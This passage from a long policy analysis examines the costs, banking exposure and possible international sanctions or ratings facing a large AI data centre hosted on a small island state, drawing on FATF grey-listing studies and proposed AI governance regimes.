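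| | Per megawatt | 150 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, electrical equipment and cooling | $12 million | $1.8 billion |
| Servers, chips and internal network | $30 million | $4.5 billion |
| Total | $42 million | $6.3 billion |

Real costs could differ a good deal. TechNewsTT reports that transformer prices have more than doubled since 2019. The government's figure is a partial check on the assumed costs. If the total is not far above $5 billion, and all of it went to the first 450 MW of data centres and none to the steel plant, it would be about $11 million per megawatt. That is close to the assumed cost of the buildings and leaves nothing for the computers. Either the government left out the chips, perhaps because tenants would bring their own, or its estimate is much too low.

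For electricity, the example uses two prices, both of them assumptions:

- At $60 per MWh, the site's 1.05 million MWh would cost about $63 million a year. This is slightly above what Trinidadian businesses paid in June 2025.
- At $300 per MWh, the bill would be about $315 million. This represents an island that burns imported diesel.

The $300 price is plausible, though no published quotation supports it. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a good generator turns about 40 per cent of that into electricity, so one MWh takes about 250 litres. At $1 a litre, the fuel costs $250, before engines and staff.

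The higher bill would exceed the economic output of the Marshall Islands, which was an estimated $281 million in 2024. An island with an economy of that size could not simply add a large AI site to its grid.

### Who pays whom

This table covers construction and the first five years of operation. It assumes that electricity costs $60 per MWh, a third of the building cost goes to local firms, 150 local employees earn an average of $40,000 a year, taxes and fees total $10 million a year, and network links cost another $10 million a year.

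| Payment | Payer and payee | Amount | Must it cross an island bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Operator to foreign manufacturers | $4,500 million | No |
| Construction, foreign part | Operator to foreign contractors and equipment makers | $1,200 million | No |
| Construction, local part | Operator or main contractor to local firms | $600 million | Yes, in most cases |
| Electricity | Operator to the island's power company | $315 million | Yes, unless the power company has an account abroad |
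| Fuel for the power company | Power company to its fuel supplier | Included in the electricity bill | Yes, and also a correspondent if the fuel is imported |
| Network links | Operator to cable and telecoms companies | $50 million | Mostly no, if the companies bank abroad |
| Wages | Operator to local staff | $30 million | Yes, unless it pays in cash |
| Taxes and fees | Operator to the government | $50 million | Usually |
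| Customer revenue | Customers to operator | More than $1 billion a year to cover costs | No |

The operator would spend $6,745 million. About 15 per cent of that, or $995 million, would pass through the island's banks, most of it for local construction. Once the site was running, electricity, wages and taxes would come to about $79 million a year. If electricity cost $300 per MWh, the share passing through the island's banks would rise to 28 per cent.

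The operator needs about $1,080 million a year in revenue to cover its costs, before interest and profit, if the computers last five years and the buildings twenty. Customers could pay all of this into an account in New York.

### Buying the hardware from abroad

An operator can usually buy its hardware without using the host state's banks. If an American company orders $500 million of servers from a manufacturer in California, the money never leaves the United States.

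This is not true if the buyer is a local company. A government might insist on a local partner, or the operator might set up a subsidiary on the island to own the equipment. If that subsidiary paid from a local account, the $500 million would have to come in through the island bank's correspondent and go out the same way. Under the monthly limits one Belizean bank faced in 2016, the outgoing payment alone would take ten months.

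A 10 per cent import tax on $4.5 billion of servers would also bring a payment of $450 million onto the island, about the cost of seven years of electricity at $60 per MWh. A special economic zone would probably waive the tax, since zones usually offer such relief to attract businesses.

A government short of foreign currency might go further and require the operator to bring its earnings into the country. Over $1 billion a year of customer revenue would then depend on the local bank and its correspondent bank, and the operator would lose the main advantage of banking abroad. The operator would probably refuse to build on those terms.

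Exporting the most advanced American AI chips can require a US government licence, whichever bank makes the payment.

### Why local power is more exposed

The site can't run without electricity, though electricity costs far less than the computers. The assumed $4.5 billion of hardware loses about $2.5 million of its value each day over five years, whether or not it is running. A day's electricity costs about $173,000. If a payment problem cut off the power, the operator would lose about 14 times as much in hardware value each day as it would have spent on electricity. The operator would therefore have good reason to pay months in advance or keep a large deposit with the power company.

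If an island loses its correspondent bank, the effect on its electricity supply depends on where its fuel comes from. Trinidad's utility buys gas from another state company, so it can keep its power stations running without sending money abroad until it needs foreign spare parts. The country has also begun to import gas from Venezuela, according to one of Javeed's industry sources, and those imports would need foreign payments too.

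On an island that generates its electricity from diesel, the power company has to keep paying foreign fuel suppliers. A 150 MW site would need about 263 million litres a year, or 720,000 litres a day, roughly 1,700 times what HavenCo burned at its busiest. At $1 a litre, the power company would send about $22 million abroad every month. If the company's bank lost its only correspondent bank, the company could run the site only until its stored diesel ran out. Finding a new correspondent usually takes six to nine months, so the company would need to store 130 to 200 million litres to keep the site running. In the Pacific, the World Bank's planned standby service might handle the payments until the bank found a new correspondent.

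A large operator would bring in far more money but would not necessarily make the island's account more attractive to its correspondent bank. If the correspondent charges $20 a payment, twelve monthly transfers from the operator earn it $240 a year, whatever their size. It would gain more if the operator left money on deposit. If the correspondent earned 2 per cent on an average balance of $13 million, it would make $260,000 a year, more than enough to pay for extra checks on a small account. It would still have to decide whether that income justified the risk of serving the operator.

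Paying wages is less of a problem than paying for electricity. The assumed payroll is $500,000 a month, and Nauruans managed with cash for years after their bank failed. Paying staff in cash would be a nuisance for them and a security risk, but it would not shut down a site worth billions.

### If the operator buys its own fuel

An operator on an island that generates its electricity from diesel could build its own power station and pay a fuel trader in Singapore or Houston from its foreign account. The island's banks would then not handle the fuel bill, which would otherwise be the largest regular payment needing the island's correspondent bank.

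This would cost little compared with the rest of the project. If generators cost $1 million per megawatt, 200 MW, including some spare capacity, would cost $200 million, about 3 per cent of the cost of the site. The operator would probably have to build them anyway, because a small island does not have 150 MW to spare. Tanks and a berth for tankers would cost extra. A ship carrying 35 million litres would have to arrive about every seven weeks.

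The remaining payments on the island would be small. Wages and taxes would come to $16 million a year, plus rent and port charges, if the operator paid for its own fuel. The operator could bring in enough money for several months at a time. It might also pay some fees into an account the government held abroad, as Belize's large exporters did with their dollars.

Generating its own power would change less for an operator in Trinidad. Shaw's letter mentions power generation, so Hummingbird may be considering it. But a gas-fired power station at Debe would still need gas from the National Gas Company, so the operator would be paying a different state company. It might also have to pay the $5.30 or $6 that other industries pay for gas, and lose the cheap power that attracted it.

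Buying fuel abroad protects the operator from the island's banking problems, but the trader, the shipping company or their banks could still stop dealing with the operator.

### If the operator's own bank refuses

All the money in the example starts in the operator's foreign account, including the 15 per cent that later passes through an island bank, so the operator can't pay anyone if it loses its own bank. If the island loses its correspondent bank, the operator has trouble paying local bills.

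An operator's bank might refuse only payments to the island, like the four banks' dollar ban on Nauru in 1999. The operator could still pay a Californian manufacturer for servers, provided the bank did not ask where they were going. But it could no longer send money to the island for electricity and wages, even if the island's correspondent was willing to receive it, and would have to find another bank for this fairly small part of its business.

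A bank might instead refuse any business connected with the site. Before handling payments for $6.3 billion of construction, it would certainly ask what the computers were for and where they would stand. If it withdrew, the operator would need a new bank for all its payments and would have to explain why the old one had left. US sanctions on the operator would have a similar effect, since American banks would have to block its payments wherever they were going. Cryptocurrency would be a poor substitute, because most manufacturers, power companies and tax offices want ordinary money.

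Banks have a stronger commercial reason to keep this customer than they had to keep Belize's banks, each of which earned them about $80,000 a year. Lending even half of $6.3 billion at a margin of one percentage point would earn $31.5 million a year, enough to pay for a very careful review. A bank would therefore be unlikely to refuse because of the cost, and the operator's conduct and the attitude of the bank's own government would matter much more.

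Lenders could stop a project earlier than a bank that only handled its payments. They usually release a construction loan in instalments and can withhold the next one if the borrower breaks the loan's conditions. An operator that had installed a third of its computers when the lenders withdrew would need to raise several billion dollars elsewhere. Hummingbird, which has not yet announced any financing, would have to satisfy its lenders before it could order most of its hardware.

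The operator's size and other business affect how easily it could find another bank. GZERO Media reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all invested in data centres in Malaysia, and that China's Range IDC has committed $5 billion to one in Indonesia. Such companies have banks in many countries and other revenue, so they could survive the loss of one account, but they also have the most to lose from defying their home governments. A company created for a single island site has less to lose, but it has no other income and no long history with any bank. When HavenCo ran short of money, it could rely on its founders' credit cards, but those would not cover a day's electricity for a 150 MW site.

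## Whether hosting unregulated computing could get a state listed

A bank that could earn tens of millions of dollars a year from an island AI site would want a good reason to turn it away. Under anti-money-laundering rules, the bank would have one if the operator handled criminal money or hid its owners, but not simply because no government supervised the computers. Since 2023, researchers have proposed separate systems for rating countries on AI, and a few of these proposals include financial sanctions.

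### What banks must look for now

The FATF's *grey list* (2026) covers countries with "strategic deficiencies" in their defences against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing. Money laundering means handling or disguising the proceeds of crime, and proliferation financing means paying for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A company does none of these things by buying processors with investors' money, training an AI model on a remote island and selling access to it, even if no official inspects its work.

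A new criminal law could change this. Suppose the United States made it a crime to train very large AI models without a licence, and an operator trained one on an island that allowed it. The FATF's minimum standard requires a country to treat the operator's revenue as criminal proceeds only if the training was also a crime where it took place. But a country may drop that condition and treat the revenue as criminal proceeds if the training would have been a crime at home. If the United States did so, an American bank that knowingly handled the revenue could be laundering money, even though the operator had broken no law on the island.

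Even without such a law, a bank might have to act if it learned one of the following facts about a site.

| What the bank learns | Why it matters | Who would probably lose service |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can show who owns the operator | Banks must identify the people behind a customer | The operator, and other local companies if the country's registry routinely hides owners |
| The operator rents computers to someone under sanctions | Banks must block or refuse the payments that the sanctions cover | The operator |
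| The chips left their country of origin without a required licence | The seller's income may be the proceeds of smuggling, or the purchase may be proliferation financing if the chips serve a weapons programme | The seller and the operator |
| Customers use the computers for fraud or ransomware | The rent may come from victims' money | The operator, and the country's banks if officials refuse to investigate |

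Banks could find it hard to spot illegally exported chips. A distributor might order $50 million of processors for a real data centre in Singapore, then ship them on to an island it had no licence to supply. The sale would look ordinary to the distributor's bank unless the bank also saw the later shipping papers.

Most of these discoveries would lead the bank to close the operator's account but wouldn't put the host state on a list, because the FATF judges a country's whole system. When it grey-listed Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026, it told them to improve supervision, reports of suspicious transactions and records of who owns companies, according to *FATF Gray-lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea* (2026). A host state that let anonymous companies run large computer sites would have the same problem with ownership records, as would a state that registered anonymous shipping companies.

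The FATF is also slow, and may not look closely at a very small country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold 2021), explains that a country with a poor evaluation usually has a year to fix the main problems before the FATF lists it. Other countries can nominate a country for review, but this is rare and needs the agreement of all FATF members. The FATF's procedures are meant to spare small countries that have little effect on the financial system. An AI site might not change that, since about 85 per cent of the spending in the 150 MW example would not pass through the island's banks. The current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, so a site could run for a long time before assessors arrived.

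A single government could move faster. The US Treasury could use section 311, as it did against Nauru, but it would first have to find a money-laundering concern. Sanctions on the operator would not require that finding, because governments also impose sanctions for foreign policy and national security reasons.

Banks can refuse a customer without any of these grounds. The IMF repeatedly warned the Marshall Islands that lawful digital ventures could lead its last correspondent bank to withdraw, because the bank's decision depended on whether it was still comfortable with the risk.

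### A certificate for countries

The most developed plan for rating countries on AI borrows partly from the FATF. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards for AI companies and data centres, and whether its regulators could enforce them.

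Members would refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to countries without a certificate, and would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from those countries. If an uncertified island obtained chips anyway and hosted the training of a model, a German company that used the model to design a medical device could not sell the device in member countries.

The export rule would probably work better than the import rule. Customs officers can inspect a crate of processors, but a copy of an AI model doesn't show where it was trained. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A company could also use the model for internal work, such as planning deliveries, and leave no trace of the model in anything it sold.

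The plan would also discourage members from quietly trading with uncertified countries. After a transition period, a country might have to write the restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Sanctions often fail because each government would rather let others bear the cost, but under this plan a government that kept selling chips to the island would risk losing its own access to members' markets.

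Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and, if a country fails, can stop its airlines from flying to the United States. A small country may put up with a bad report, but losing flights to New York would be much more serious.

Trager and colleagues cite the FATF as a model, but they propose restricting trade rather than payments. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan from the Oxford research centre GovAI, also describes exclusion from valuable trade relationships. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model* recommends the FATF as a guide for the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on rules for advanced AI. But it cautions that the FATF's lists do not transfer easily to AI safety.

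### From trade limits to sanctions

Later proposals target the computers more directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that authorities could revoke an operator's licence to use its chips, make the chips switch themselves off after a set amount of computing, or restrict trade with violators. Chips that switch themselves off would give authorities some control even after reaching an island, provided the owner could not disable the mechanism.

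In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go much further. MIRI argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000.

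A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban. A 150 MW site with 100,000 such chips could reach the ban in less than three hours. HavenCo's five racks would have exceeded the limit if they had been filled with modern AI servers, since two of these typically hold 16 chips.

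Members of the agreement would respond in stages to countries that stayed outside it. They would begin with export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions, then to other ways of disrupting the project. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds restrictions on assets, which could include freezing an operator's bank account.

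A version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more explicit. Article I obliges members to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-member countries. Article XII lists trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans among the steps that members should normally try before using force. Force could mean cyber sabotage, seizing chips or a military attack on the site. An island that hosted such a project could therefore face sanctions or an attack as well as the loss of bank accounts. The measures in these drafts apply to work towards superintelligence and other activities the treaty bans, so they would not authorise sanctions against a data centre merely because it had no regulator.

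In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) proposes a system for AI based on the FATF model. Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group, thinks finance is a better guide than nuclear arms control because private companies develop AI on commercial equipment spread around the world. Expert panels would assess both companies and countries. Those that complied would gain access to markets, and the others would face rising costs. Wagman does not say whether those costs would include bank measures or chip controls.

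| Proposal | Pressure on those who do not comply | Role of finance |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | No chips from members, and no sales to members of products that depend on uncertified AI | None proposed |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Lost computing licences, chips that switch off, trade restrictions | Not among the suggested penalties |
| Scher and colleagues and the related drafts | Export controls, then sanctions, then disruption or force | Economic sanctions and asset restrictions |
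| Wagman | Less market access and rising costs | Not specified |

None of these plans is in force, and governments do not yet agree on what a rating should measure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares rules for general-purpose AI in jurisdictions including the European Union, South Korea and Singapore. Nearly all address the same four functions, but they differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or the type of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea refer to a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. An assessor could not simply rank these systems from weak to strong, and would find it even harder to judge an island that governs AI through its data protection law.

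Chip controls would also act at a different stage from bank measures, so the two would work best together. A company that can't buy processors can't open a large site. Once the processors are on the island, a chip ban can only stop the company from expanding or replacing them, whereas sanctions could still interfere with fuel, wages and customers' payments.

### What happens to a country on a list

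Kida and Paetzold tested whether grey-listing reduces foreign investment. Investment also depends on American interest rates, commodity prices, credit ratings and much else, so they had 2,842 possible control variables, counting variations and combinations. They chose among them with lasso, a statistical method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They used it once to find which variables predicted capital inflows and once to find which predicted a listing, then estimated the effect of listing while controlling for both sets.

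The sample covered 81 countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which the FATF had listed. Around the time of a listing, capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5 per cent). The data are quarterly, so a country with a yearly GDP of $10 billion would receive about $190 million less in a quarter. Foreign direct investment, which would include most of the money for a foreign-owned data centre, fell by 3 per cent of GDP.

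The exact figure is uncertain. Only about 0.7 per cent of the observations came from periods around a listing. When Kida and Paetzold counted one quarter on either side of the announcement instead of three, the estimated fall shrank to 4.8 per cent. Their sample also left out Nauru, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands, so it provides little direct evidence about the smallest economies.

Earlier researchers had often found much smaller effects. In a 2009 study that Kida and Paetzold review, Kudrle found little systematic effect from listing on bank business in 38 tax havens. In 2016, Collin, Cook and Soramaki found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments through SWIFT but did not consistently send fewer. If the same pattern held for a data haven, an operator's transfers to the island for electricity and wages would be more exposed than the island's payments for imported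 fuel. The power company would still suffer eventually, because the island's banks use incoming dollars to pay for imports.

The newest large study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), also finds a smaller effect than Kida and Paetzold did. The paper, written for the Inter-American Development Bank, uses data on 86 countries, 45 of them listed, and estimates that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. In the $10 billion economy, that would be $33 million to $65 million a quarter.

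Lagarda and Verastegui also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and found an immediate drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Investors can read about a country's weaknesses long before it is listed, so the drop suggests that publication itself affects flows. They note that many banks rate countries with automated systems, which they typically update only when the official list appears. An AI list could have a similar effect if banks added it to those systems, but they would have little reason to do so unless a regulator expected it or being on the list indicated a risk of sanctions.

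Only 40 to 70 per cent of the effect disappeared when a country came off the list. Banks may need to reopen files, repeat checks and rebuild relationships they had ended, which takes longer than closing an account. A small state that hosted an AI site for two years could face suspicious banks for longer than that.

The evidence therefore supports a moderate effect in most countries, probably closer to the newer estimate than to 7.6 per cent. It does not show what would happen to a country that depended on one foreign project worth more than its economy. A company that could earn large profits from such a site might accept the extra checks even if they deterred an ordinary hotel investor.

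### Vanuatu and a list made for tax

Vanuatu came off the FATF's grey list in June 2018, but in February 2026 it was still on a different kind of list, the European Union's list of non-cooperative countries for tax purposes. The only other Pacific jurisdictions on the EU list were Palau and American Samoa, according to PINA's *Blacklisting squeeze hits Vanuatu families and businesses, the regulator VFSC warns* (2026).

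PINA reports that the EU tax list makes foreign banks more cautious about Vanuatu, which can mean more checks, higher costs and sometimes closed accounts, although the list does not order banks to stop making payments. The Vanuatu Financial Services Commission says that global pressure and tighter banking rules have slowed investment and made simple banking harder. Its head, Branan Karae, said that farming and tourism had done well but that global standards made it difficult for foreign banks to meet the country's needs.

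This is an official's view, not a measurement, and Karae's quoted remarks are about global standards in general. Other Pacific countries have lost correspondents on a similar scale, so the tax list probably can't explain most of Vanuatu's losses. Still, the case makes it plausible that banks would treat a bad AI rating as a warning about the whole country, even if the raters meant it only to influence AI policy.

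### The AI rules small states have

Few offshore centres have laws written for AI. In early 2026, two lawyers at the offshore firm Harneys wrote in Cayman Finance's *The use and regulation of artificial intelligence offshore* that they knew of no offshore jurisdiction that comprehensively regulated AI.

| Place | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | Planned a draft AI framework by mid-2027, and had a preliminary policy for the civil service |
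| Bermuda | Its financial regulator had published a discussion paper on AI in financial services |
| Jersey | No specific AI law, but a business group had issued guidelines |
| British Virgin Islands | No specific AI law, but data protection, contract and financial rules applied |
| Anguilla | No AI framework |

None of the five seems to advertise the gap as an attraction. Anguilla brought in $39 million in 2024, nearly a quarter of its revenue, by selling web addresses that end in ".ai". Each sale is small and needs no data centre on the island, so the government profits from AI without hosting anything that another country might object to.

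The Cayman Islands would have much to lose from becoming a refuge for unregulated computing. Its financial industry handles transactions for clients around the world, and it was on the FATF's grey list in 2021. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI part of the islands' digital strategy, says that Cayman wants to use its existing regulators to oversee AI. A much poorer state without a large financial industry might choose differently, as Nauru did when it sold bank licences.

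### Who would suffer from a bad rating

Many small states that had done nothing wrong would fail a rating based on the quality of their AI regulator. The Cayman Islands has 89,000 people and no dedicated AI regulator. Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that data protection authorities in small island states have between one and five technical staff. Even rich countries have struggled with AI regulation. Deasey-Weinstein notes that the European Union set aside about €1 billion to carry out its AI law, yet by May 2026 only 8 of its 27 members had named a single contact point for it.

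Small states would also have had little say in the standards. Deasey-Weinstein cites a 2024 United Nations report which found that 118 countries took no part in any of seven major international efforts on AI governance. A government could reasonably object to losing trade or banking links under rules it had no chance to influence.

An exemption for countries without large computer sites would answer much of this objection. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that six large cloud companies together offered computing in only 39 countries in October 2023, none of them a Pacific or Caribbean island. An assessor could therefore ignore most small states until they approved a site above a certain size. A 150 MW data centre would be hard to hide, because it needs a power station, a cable and a steady supply of fuel or gas.

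Hosting the site would also give a small state some power to regulate it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that governments can impose their rules more easily on computers in their own territory than on those abroad. An island could require the operator to identify its customers or let inspectors in, and could cut off the electricity if the operator refused. The island's officials would need expert help to understand what they saw.

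Trager and colleagues propose that the international organisation monitor AI companies directly for countries that ask it to. Shareef suggests standards that a government could meet in stages, with technical staff shared through bodies such as the Pacific Islands Forum. Deasey-Weinstein wants proper funding to build smaller countries' capacity to govern AI, and says they are "not asking for a lower standard". This help would be useful to a state that wanted to comply, but it would not persuade a state whose income depended on refusing.

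Some of the harm from such a refusal would fall on ordinary residents, though few of them would have chosen the policy or worked at the site. Research that Lagarda and Verastegui review links grey-listing to lower aid and less lending by development banks, so the harm might extend beyond trade. An island that relies on aid could lose more money this way than it earned from the site's licence fees.

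Exemptions for food, fuel, medicine and remittances could reduce the harm, but only if banks are willing to use them. FinCEN's advisory on Nauru allowed legitimate business but left banks to pay for the extra checks. An exemption for diesel would have the same weakness if a bank had to prove that none of the fuel went to the data centre. Governments could avoid part of this problem by naming the operator and its suppliers instead of the country.

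Pressure on banks or chip sellers might also push business into less visible channels. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that their figures exclude money sent through informal transfer services or stablecoins, so some of the money that seemed to disappear may have moved to those channels. Kida and Paetzold found signs of a similar shift, but not enough to account for most of the fall in investment.

Chips can also move to places where they are harder to monitor. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that if advanced chips were reaching China despite American export controls, they were probably going into private clusters rather than public clouds. A public cloud company that openly broke the rules could lose its supply from Nvidia, whereas Nvidia might never notice a private company. If a rating persuaded well-known cloud companies to avoid an island, the operators still willing to go there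 might be the hardest for outsiders to monitor.
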